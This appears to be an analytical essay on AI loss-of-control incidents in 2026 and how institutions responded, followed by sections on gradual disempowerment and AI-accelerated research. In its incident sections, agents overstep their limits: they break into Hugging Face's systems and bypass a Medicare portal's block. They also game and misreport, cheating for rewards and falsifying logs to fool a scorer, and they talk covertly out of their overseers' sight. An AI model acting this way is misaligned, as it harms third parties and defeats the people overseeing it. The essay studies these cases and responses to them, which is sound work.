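The scale is based on imagined cases. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them detailed enough to estimate a cost. The least costly came to about $30 billion and four ended in human extinction, so all 12 were too costly to count as deviations. They also used cost to measure both how severe a failure is and how hard it is to stop, which hides an important kind of failure in which a model does little damage at first but nobody can get rid of it.

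The two best-documented cases of 2026 were both deviations, since the published accounts give no sign of losses anywhere near $1.4 billion. People also had not fully lost control, because OpenAI could shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing. The cases therefore test institutions at the easiest level.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, but the company had reasons to act much earlier. Its technical report of August 26, 2026 gives the following dates:

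- May 12–13: Agents in training, which are supposed to work separately, begin leaving one another notes on a shared software server.
- About May 26: A team at OpenAI sees an agent using this message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- June 27: A security alert leads responders to the message board again. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test.
- July 4–6: The agents' activity crashes the server. Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of it, so they take it offline and rebuild it.
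- July 7: The tests resume.
- July 8: Agents set up a new message board and get onto the internet.
- July 11–13: Agents break into Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- July 17: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- July 19–20: After another alert, OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible. It tells Hugging Face and begins containment.
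- July 23–29: OpenAI shuts down the family of models that did most of the damage. It finds and shuts down one more version on July 29.

Senator Sanders's figure of nearly two weeks fits these dates if he counted from July 8, when the agents got out.

Mowshowitz's account that OpenAI missed the message board for months is true of the leaders responsible for incidents, but not of their staff, some of whom had seen it. OpenAI writes that those leaders did not know about the board, or did not see why it mattered, when they dealt with the server in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on others. More sensors would not have fixed the failure to act, because the people who saw the board needed a rule that agents secretly talking to one another is a reason to stop a test, and needed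 to know whom to call. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviors staff must escalate and who may pause a test or isolate a system.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, which supports the view that well-defended companies make everyone safer. But it could not identify the attacker. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned the answer almost by accident. Its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If the companies had compared technical evidence when they spoke on July 17, they might have made the connection three days sooner.

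Recovery was incomplete at first. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's server. Shutting down a misaligned model may not be enough if another model can continue what it started.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

The other case involved a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent bypassed the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

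Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released in parliament on November 23, to reconstruct what happened after the breach. The breach occurred early on June 19 in eastern Australia (June 18 in California). The Australian government received OpenAI's email 83 days later, on September 10, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after that.

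| Period, in Australian time | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, has not noticed the breach. OpenAI has it on record by the end of this period |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knows but has not notified Australia |
| September 10 to September 19 | 9 | Services Australia has the email, but the prime minister's office does not know |

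OpenAI waited at least four weeks to pass on what it knew. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman in September, a week before the government received formal notice. OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security holes. Nobody at Services Australia looked at it for almost 36 hours, and a weekend then added to the delay. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, rated its impact as low, and took the portal offline that evening. The hole had stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, and a human attacker could have used it too.

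Services Australia handled the matter as an ordinary security incident, and after the slow start it did so competently. But it did not contact Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier that year. The institute's experts were best placed to ask why an agent had ignored a refusal, yet they were among the last to hear about it. On September 19, a minister's aide suggested bringing the institute in, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

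### What quicker responders could have prevented

A faster Australian government could have saved at most nine of the 92 days. Requiring OpenAI to report the breach as soon as it knew would have saved about another month. To save the other 54 days, either OpenAI or Services Australia would have had to detect the breach when it happened. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had failed to detect it.

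None of this would have prevented the breach, which seems to have taken about an hour. OpenAI could have prevented it with an agent that accepted a refusal or with tighter limits on what the agent could reach, and Services Australia could have prevented it with a safer portal. The portal was outdated, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected system.

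The attack on Hugging Face built up over weeks, which gave OpenAI more chances to stop it. If staff had ended the test on June 27, or kept all such tests paused in July until someone could explain what the agents were doing, the attack would not have happened when it did. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system may give less warning of future incidents, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate.

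Governments could have done very little in those weeks. Even if a law had required OpenAI to report the compromised server on July 5, officials would have had only two days to understand the report before the tests resumed.

Stopping the tests would also have left the model unchanged. On July 5 and 6, engineers fixed the security hole by repairing the server and changing how agents connected to it, but they did not address the agents' behavior. On July 8, agents that OpenAI had trained while the old message board existed built a new one by another method.

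OpenAI traced the behavior partly to training, where models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating and did so more often as training went on. The test made the behavior worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved and some of which may be impossible. Agents that had no honest way to complete a task kept looking for another way, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some trials.

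In either case, therefore, the developer would have had to do most of the preparation that would have helped. Giving legislatures more time would have reduced the risk only if they had used it to make developers prepare.

### Watching from outside

Both victims depended on OpenAI to tell them what had attacked them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) draw on Apollo's three-level scale in *Signals in the Noise*, which examines whether outsiders could detect an escaped AI system without the developer's help. From a review of earlier work and interviews with 14 experts, they list 12 kinds of evidence such a system might leave in public or partly public places. They are most confident in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of them for every step of its reasoning.

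A simpler method, already in use, is to look for incidents in conversations with AI systems that users have posted publicly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 of these conversations. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming in those from October 2025 to March 2026, with nearly five times as many in the last month as in the first. Growing use of AI agents could explain some of that increase.

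These methods would probably not have caught OpenAI's agents, which ran on the company's own computers, where heavy traffic is normal, and had no users who might post their conversations. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources can't reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and warn that outsiders will see less as more AI runs on private machines. Outside monitoring could still show that a developer's reports are incomplete, but someone must first require the developer to report.

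### From a public inbox to a hotline

On November 10, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one that asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for misaligned behavior as well as cyber incidents. The government did not publish the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty to report and set no start date. According to HeadTopics, the government also plans a new AI safety regulator that could evaluate models and impose penalties. Companies that report promptly could get some protection from those penalties.

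The mention of misaligned behavior is important because a rule that applied only to serious damage would have let OpenAI keep quiet about an agent that broke into a government system after being refused access. Services Australia rated that breach as low impact, which was right judging by the damage. Protecting those who report promptly is also sensible, since a company that expects punishment for what it finds has a reason not to look.

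A reporting deadline would most naturally start when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring would rarely have anything to report. A reporting rule would therefore work much better alongside a duty to monitor agents and keep logs. OpenAI has begun to set its own deadlines. According to news reports that an Australian ministerial aide passed on in September, it promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed minor investigation.

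Reporting between countries is at an earlier stage. On September 25, 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for superintelligence. Neither announcement, as quoted, defines an incident or sets a deadline for warning the other country. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

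Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese government portal instead of an Australian one, Chinese officials might have mistaken the intrusion from American computers for an American attack. Even with a channel, the US government could not have explained the intrusion until OpenAI discovered it, nearly two months later, and chose to report it.

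A hotline between the US and China is of little use if the officials at either end have nothing to report. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue for this reason that both countries need domestic reporting first. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, although some states have passed reporting laws. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million, while Britain's equivalent has nearly $90 million. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

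### Systems that hide or outrun the responders

OpenAI's agents crashed a server and openly described their attempts at deception in their written reasoning. A far more capable system might avoid such mistakes, and people might detect it too late or never. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

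Speed was already a problem in July, when the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several computer clusters. By comparison, Services Australia took nearly three times that long to open an email.

There were also early signs of concealment. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions because they wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would read them. They succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. OpenAI writes that none of the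 tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's figure. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers, but a system that was trying to fool them might start with the same techniques.

Automatic pauses, like those in OpenAI's training guidelines, can speed up containment. But they depend on a monitor raising an alert, so they don't stop a model that deceives its monitors.

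Planning can also save time. Stix and colleagues want emergency response plans that cover many situations and are easy to put into action. A plan should specify who can shut down what, and people should rehearse it, because an untested plan may fail as soon as someone doesn't answer an email. OpenAI's published reforms include automated attacks on its own defenses but describe no drills for the people who would have to respond. In September, Australian officials were still working out by text message whom they should inform, and their practice came from two real incidents rather than drills.

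Defenders can grant that responders would probably lose to a superintelligence that had already escaped. They argue that people who handle early failures well are less likely to build one they can't control, because each failure produces evidence about how models go wrong and a precedent for dealing with the next. The events of 2026 partly support this argument. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search through billions of past agent runs, which is how it found the Medicare breach. That breach then led Australia to plan a regulator and reporting rules. Neither case settles whether lessons from clumsy agents will hold for systems that can hide, which is the same disagreement as the one over first tries.

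Stix and colleagues add that response institutions would still be needed even if alignment were solved. An aligned system can still malfunction, and the malfunction could lead to loss of control if the system has enough power and access.

The value of early failures depends on finding out why they happened, but OpenAI and METR explain the attack on Hugging Face differently. OpenAI describes agents trying to steal the answers to their test, while METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for training the behavior away, since better protection for the answers would not discourage an agent that was trying to deceive the scorer.

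METR's investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to review most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did not ask them to examine the earlier incidents in training, where much of the behavior began, or the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

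Weeks before it published this report, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

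METR's account supports the case for a law letting investigators enter companies without an invitation. Its investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admit that while editing and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have to consider future invitations.

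## When loss of control is gradual

Investigations start with an incident, such as the two involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. But people could also lose control of AI without any system escaping or attacking anyone. Offices, companies and ministries would each hand over a little more of their work, usually for good reasons, until they could no longer take it back. This slow loss of human influence, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, is called gradual disempowerment.

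If people lose control partly because AI replaces them at work, the speed at which society absorbs that change becomes a safety matter. This makes gradual loss of control the hardest case for critics of the adaptation benchmark, who treat job losses and misalignment as separate problems and point out that retraining workers doesn't align a model.

### How institutions could stop needing people

The best-known version of the argument comes from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. It goes roughly like this:

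1. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly reliably because they could not run without them.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in most of the roles that gave them this importance.
3. Decision-makers come under pressure to replace people. Those who refuse lose out to those who don't.
4. Institutions can then grow without looking after people, so they have less reason to do so.
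5. People try to protect their position in one area by using their power in another, but they are losing power there too.

A government that wants to do something unpopular needs officials to process the paperwork and police to enforce the order, and some of them may refuse. Workers can also strike. If software does these jobs, the government no longer needs the cooperation of the people who used to do them, even if they keep all their legal rights.

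Culture has had a similar constraint, because a way of life that left its members unable to work or feed themselves would not have lasted long. Such a way of life could last if machines did the work.

The fifth step explains why the ordinary remedies might fail. For example, voters could ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and on persuading the public that replacement is good. If they succeeded, they would have more money to spend. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of such scenarios, Jedlička (2026) says the political result that Kulveit and colleagues describe is an effective state run by AI, with no real democratic participation.

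None of this requires an AI system to seek power, or even to disobey. The weakest step in the argument is probably the first. Many governments support pensioners and severely disabled people whose labor they don't need, so usefulness can't be the only reason institutions look after people. A defender could answer that pensioners vote and their children work and pay taxes, and nobody has seen what a state does when hardly anyone is useful to it.

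### Measurable goals and lost jobs

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a related kind of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his first scenario, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but not goals they can't. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than safety. If it uses powerful AI to reduce reported crime, the AI may eventually suppress complaints and hide police failures because this lowers the number more effectively than preventing crime.

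People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complicated, choosing measures would become too hard for people, and they would hand that work to AI too. Christiano expects real disagreement about whether anything has gone wrong, partly because many people would be getting richer. There might never be a moment when most people agreed that they had lost control.

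He presents this as a result of failing to align AI with what people intend. The systems are therefore misaligned as defined here, since nobody intended the police software to hide crime. But the misalignment may be hard to find, because the software does well on whatever its owners measure, which could include tests of alignment.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a simpler path from labor displacement to loss of autonomy. AI with general capabilities comes into wide use, companies replace workers with it, and people who can no longer earn a living can't afford what they need to survive. Chin classifies this risk as unintentional and caused by many interacting agents, so there is no single system to blame or switch off. The risk is hard to prevent at the source because people want capable AI, so most mitigation has to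 happen after companies and governments adopt it.

Chin's pathway is not independent evidence for gradual disempowerment, since he based it on an existing description of the idea and gives no probabilities. He compares it to the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when trading algorithms that traders had taken years to adopt helped erase almost $1 trillion in market value. The crash shows that a slow change can make a sudden failure possible, but the fall and recovery together took less than half an hour, and nobody lost control of anything for long.

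| Scenario | What drives it | Does it need misaligned AI? | Would income support stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition to replace people | No | Not by itself, because people would depend on whoever paid them |
| Christiano's first scenario | AI that optimizes measures instead of what people want | Yes | No |
| Chin's pathway | Loss of jobs and wages | No | Largely, if the support were adequate and lasted |

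Wage insurance and income support would therefore help in at least one of these cases, but they would help less if the main problem were a loss of bargaining power. A government that pays everyone an income can threaten to stop paying it, and recipients who no longer work can't strike in response.

### Why the speed of change matters more here

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely available it is. People can adapt by avoiding a dangerous use, defending against the harm it might cause, or remedying the harm afterward.

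One of their examples is loss of control to AI decision-makers. Institutions come to rely on AI because it seems more efficient, without anyone intending harm. When the AI produces more work than people can check, they use other AI systems to audit it. Eventually AI makes important decisions on a large scale, and nobody can supervise them properly. If the systems are also misaligned, Bernardi and colleagues write, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

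To avoid this, regulators could keep AI out of certain decisions until its makers show that it is trustworthy, as they require trials of new drugs. To defend against it, they could require people to approve the most important decisions, audit AI decisions before anyone acts on them, and protect staff who report problems. As a remedy, an agency could have the power to remove a harmful AI system from its decision-making role, much as antitrust authorities can act against companies. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim to have shown that they would work.

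These protections all take time to set up, and AI may replace human workers and officials sooner. The need for those workers and officials has protected people until now. If AI removes that protection before legislatures and courts have built another, people will have neither for a time. Bernardi and colleagues make a similar point about harms that become permanent if nobody stops them early. For example, a country might manage the first wave of automation fairly easily, but find it much harder to act once mass unemployment had made its politics unstable. Slower AI progress would shorten the period without protection or even eliminate it.

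Gradual loss of control is an exception to the critics' claim that adaptation does not reduce the danger. It also calls for adaptation in both senses, because a country would have to absorb job losses and learn to govern the systems that replaced the workers.

Slower progress would not remove the pressure to replace people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, companies that compete on cost will still replace people, in thirty years instead of ten, unless somebody uses the extra twenty to change their incentives. Christiano thinks fast progress makes the problems worse, but he would be "scared even if we have several years".

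Bernardi and colleagues' defenses include heavy investment in making AI act as people wish even when they can't supervise it. That is a task for alignment research, so the technical problem comes up here too.

### When adapting means depending on AI

A society can also adapt to AI by relying on it, which makes the AI harder to switch off. An invented example shows how this could happen even if each decision is reasonable.

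Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 caseworkers who each decide 60 claims a month, or 60,000 in total. It buys an AI system that decides claims faster and makes fewer mistakes. For the first year, caseworkers check every decision and rarely find anything wrong. The agency stops replacing people who leave, and after five years it has 100 caseworkers, who only review the system's work. Claimants wait days instead of weeks, and most of the former staff have found other jobs.

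The agency judges the system by its speed, its cost and the number of successful appeals. After an update, the system begins to write refusal letters that people with complicated cases find confusing. Fewer of them appeal, so the agency's figures improve. The agency's measures reward discouraging appeals, though nobody told the system to do this and nobody would endorse it. When caseworkers still met claimants, they might have heard about the problem.

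When a journalist finds out, the minister has full legal authority to switch the system off, and it would not resist. But 100 caseworkers can decide only 6,000 claims a month, so the backlog would grow by 54,000 every month. If the agency needed a year to hire and train replacements, 648,000 claims would be waiting, nearly eleven months' work for the original staff. Many of those claimants would have no other income. The minister will probably leave the system on and ask the supplier to correct it, without knowing whether the supplier can.

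By the definition used here, the minister has lost some control. The off switch works, but using it would be too disruptive because the agency has cut its staff. The agency could borrow staff from another, but that wouldn't help if the others had all bought the same system and cut their staff too.

The agency could have adapted differently at each of the points that Bernardi and colleagues identify:

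- **Avoid:** let the system approve claims but not refuse them until a trial had compared its refusals with those of experienced staff.
- **Defend:** have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims from scratch, without seeing the system's answer.
- **Remedy:** keep enough trained people to handle urgent claims by hand, and practice doing so.

Deciding claims from scratch is better than approving the system's answers because people tend to stop checking a tool that is usually right. Bollinger and colleagues concluded, mostly from expert judgment rather than measurement, that human oversight gets worse as AI agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This suggests that someone has to monitor the supervisors as well as the AI, for instance by counting how often the supervisors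 catch errors planted in the system's decisions.

The remedy is expensive. If the agency had kept 400 caseworkers, they could decide 24,000 claims a month by hand, enough to cover the urgent ones if those were no more than 40% of the total. But the agency would have to pay 300 extra people every year, and in most years a finance ministry would see no benefit from the spending. A government competing to cut costs, or an agency whose neighbors have already cut theirs, will find the spending hard to defend.

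A slower transition would have helped the agency notice mistakes, but it could have deepened its dependence on the AI. If the agency had switched over in a single year, it could have rehired many of the people it had just let go. After fifteen years, most of those who knew how to decide a claim by hand would have retired. Time to adapt reduces this risk only if institutions use it to stay able to work without the AI.

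The adaptation benchmark can easily fail to detect a gradual loss of control. The agency has adapted very well by the usual indicators, since its queues are short and its former staff have work. A government that set the pace of AI by such indicators would conclude it was ready for more capable models. It would have to ask instead how long each important institution could keep going with its AI switched off.

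Dependence also makes later misalignment more dangerous. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. He said people would then have no alternative to the AI, and the AI could also stop them from taking the work back. The benefits agency faces only the first of these problems. If a later version of its system also had aims of its own, the agency would need to switch it off far more urgently but would find it no easier. Christiano doubts that people could withstand many automated systems failing together unless they had already made a large and expensive effort to depend on them less.

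### Would aligned systems warn people?

Several critics doubt that people could lose influence in this way if their AI systems were aligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, develops this objection in detail. It argues that leaders of governments and AI companies would have truthful assistants far more intelligent than any human adviser. The assistants would warn them before they lost power, and the leaders would have every reason to act. Because only a few dozen people control the leading countries and companies, they might be able to agree on a solution, with AI helping them negotiate.

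The notes also dispute the economic step. People would stop earning wages, but some would own the companies and machines and receive the income. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. As long as people had the money, they would also decide which films, books and AI companions succeeded.

On this view, a small group of people will probably become extremely powerful while everyone else loses influence. The notes contain an explicit guess that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

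One reply is that an assistant that is "aligned" in the sense of doing what its developer and user want may not give unwelcome political advice. The minister in the example could have asked an AI adviser whether the agency was becoming too dependent, but ministers who are saving money don't often look for reasons to stop. People might even prefer assistants that play down the danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes a similar scenario, in which companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and most customers dismiss the more truthful products.

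Another reply is that a warning doesn't give anyone the power to act on it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* includes a comparison with monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests, but other people and organizations in the city care about their own growth and security. The representatives can see what is happening to the monkeys but may still be unable to save the forest. The same source questions whether cleverer negotiators would reach better agreements, since they might also get better at making binding threats.

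The objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose power. It does much less to reassure people who own no shares in AI companies and hold no office, and it may not matter much to them whether they have lost their say to a machine or to a billionaire. The difference does matter for the choice of benchmark, because a few people using obedient AI to dominate the rest is a serious danger but isn't misalignment. For a reader concerned only with misalignment, the relevant cases are systems that are slightly misaligned, like the one at the agency.

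Slight misalignment might not last. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people would ask millions of AI systems, working more than 100 times as fast as humans, to improve alignment. If these systems were aligned enough to make some progress, their successors would be better aligned and would make more. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the problem would become an ordinary AI takeover. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that someone can tell real progress from work that only looks good, and in Christiano's scenario people can't.

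A further question in the notes is why losing influence to aligned AI would be bad at all. People are often selfish or incompetent, and well-aligned systems might make better decisions for them. At the benefits agency, claimants were better off for the first few years. But claimants could know this only because experienced caseworkers were still checking the decisions, and the agency's success gave it a reason to get rid of those caseworkers.

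The critic also suggests leaving most of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and they will understand it much better once it has begun. This seems the least convincing part of the criticism. The agency understood its problem well by the end, but by then fixing it had become very expensive. Keeping 300 caseworkers would have been much easier than finding 900 new ones, so at least some of the work has to come early.

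### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection, that scenarios of gradual disempowerment describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without a fight. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change makes the next one easier and meets no resistance. Jedlička thinks history involves far more conflict. People interpret what a technology is doing to them, organize, and sometimes change its course. They may do so before the harm arrives, much as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

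The AI workers' letter, the proposed ban on superintelligence and Australia's planned regulator partly support him. But these were mostly responses to hacking incidents or to the prospect of AI improving itself, so they are weaker evidence that people would resist a benefits agency that pays claims faster every year.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the question of why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that pressures in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they will often aim at the wrong things, and that countries that slow down a lot will fall behind economically and militarily. Neither answer shows that resistance must fail. Jedlička expects the future to branch, reverse and jump in ways that these scenarios leave out, but he doesn't promise that resistance would succeed. Some of the conflicts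 could also do great damage themselves.

If he is right, the timing of resistance matters a good deal. A strike by 1,000 caseworkers stops benefit payments and forces the government to negotiate. Once the agency has only 100 reviewers, the payments may continue even if they strike.

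## Whether institutions can act in time if AI speeds up AI research

People who want to resist, regulate or investigate an AI system need time to find out what it does. Until now they have usually had a few months before a stronger model replaced it, which is already too short for most legislation. If AI takes over AI research, the next model could arrive before an agency has finished reading the test results for the last one. This is the hardest case for relying on institutions to reduce the risk of misalignment, because a sound decision about one model matters little once its developer has moved on to another.

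### How AI could shorten the time between models

To build a new model, researchers think of improvements, write code, try ideas in small experiments, train the model at full scale and test the result. AI already helps with much of this. According to Scientific American, Anthropic reported that its engineers now produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years earlier. But models don't improve in proportion to the amount of code written, and the company still has to train them.

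Feedback could make a much bigger difference, because a better model speeds up research, which produces an even better model sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, introduces a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

How much time institutions have depends on whether improvements get harder to find as AI speeds up research. Suppose, for illustration, that one generation of AI models takes six months to develop and each new generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next one takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and any number of generations would fit into a single year. But if each generation needs twice as much research as the last, every generation still takes six months.

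*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three bottlenecks: harder problems, the need to retrain new models from scratch, and the computing power that experiments use. If full-scale training takes a month, better ideas can't reduce the time between models to less than a month unless developers learn to improve a model without retraining it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* predicts that months of innovation will shrink to "literally seconds", apparently without accounting for this limit.

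The presentation concludes that no bottleneck is decisive. It also warns that researchers might have the least time when they need it most, because progress could speed up just as dangerous capabilities emerge and alignment methods that used to work stop working.

### The buffers that human delays provided

Hammond bases his case for coordinated delays on the "automatic buffers" that human slowness used to leave between models. In the comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Hammond argues that these buffers are already too short. METR could no longer measure how well models work on their own on tasks longer than 13 hours, and defenders have little time to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

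Hammond expects that once AI does all the research, there will be "at minimum" a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 every 24 hours. He says such a leap now takes three to six months. By comparison, Services Australia took more than a day just to open OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

This is a projection, and Hammond shows no calculation for it. It would require progress to become roughly 90 to 180 times faster. He also says that a linear regression on past releases predicts about one new frontier model a day by January 2027. That is weak evidence, because a straight line through shrinking intervals eventually reaches zero whatever made them shrink, and because a new release need not be a leap in capability.

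By late November, daily releases still looked far off. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker, and Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models. But Hammond suspected that companies would keep most new models private by then, so public releases can't show how often companies produce new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October, or roughly one a month.

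Hammond's argument doesn't depend on the 24-hour figure, though. Even if each generation took a month, no legislature could write rules for every one, and auditors would struggle to examine them properly. He wants the leading developers to create artificial buffers between large steps in capability, so that alignment research and the rest of society can catch up.

### How much faster research has become

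The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

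METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), a large effect but less than a doubling.

Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In September it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Another Anthropic estimate was 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

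The private version of the August report was less certain than the public one, and said the company's overall acceleration might already have passed a factor of two. METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show rivals how to go faster. That's a fair reason to withhold the details, but it means lawmakers have to rely on METR's judgment.

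The evidence therefore supports roughly one doubling so far, while Hammond's scenario would take about seven more doublings. METR found that AI still mainly assisted human researchers and couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

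Outsiders already find it hard to keep up, as METR's timetable shows. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, during which the company finished training about two more models. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and the public learned this almost four months later.

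METR also never learned how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, because the company dropped that check midway. Knowing the split would have helped show whether safety research was getting its share of the speedup.

### Slow to build, quick to use

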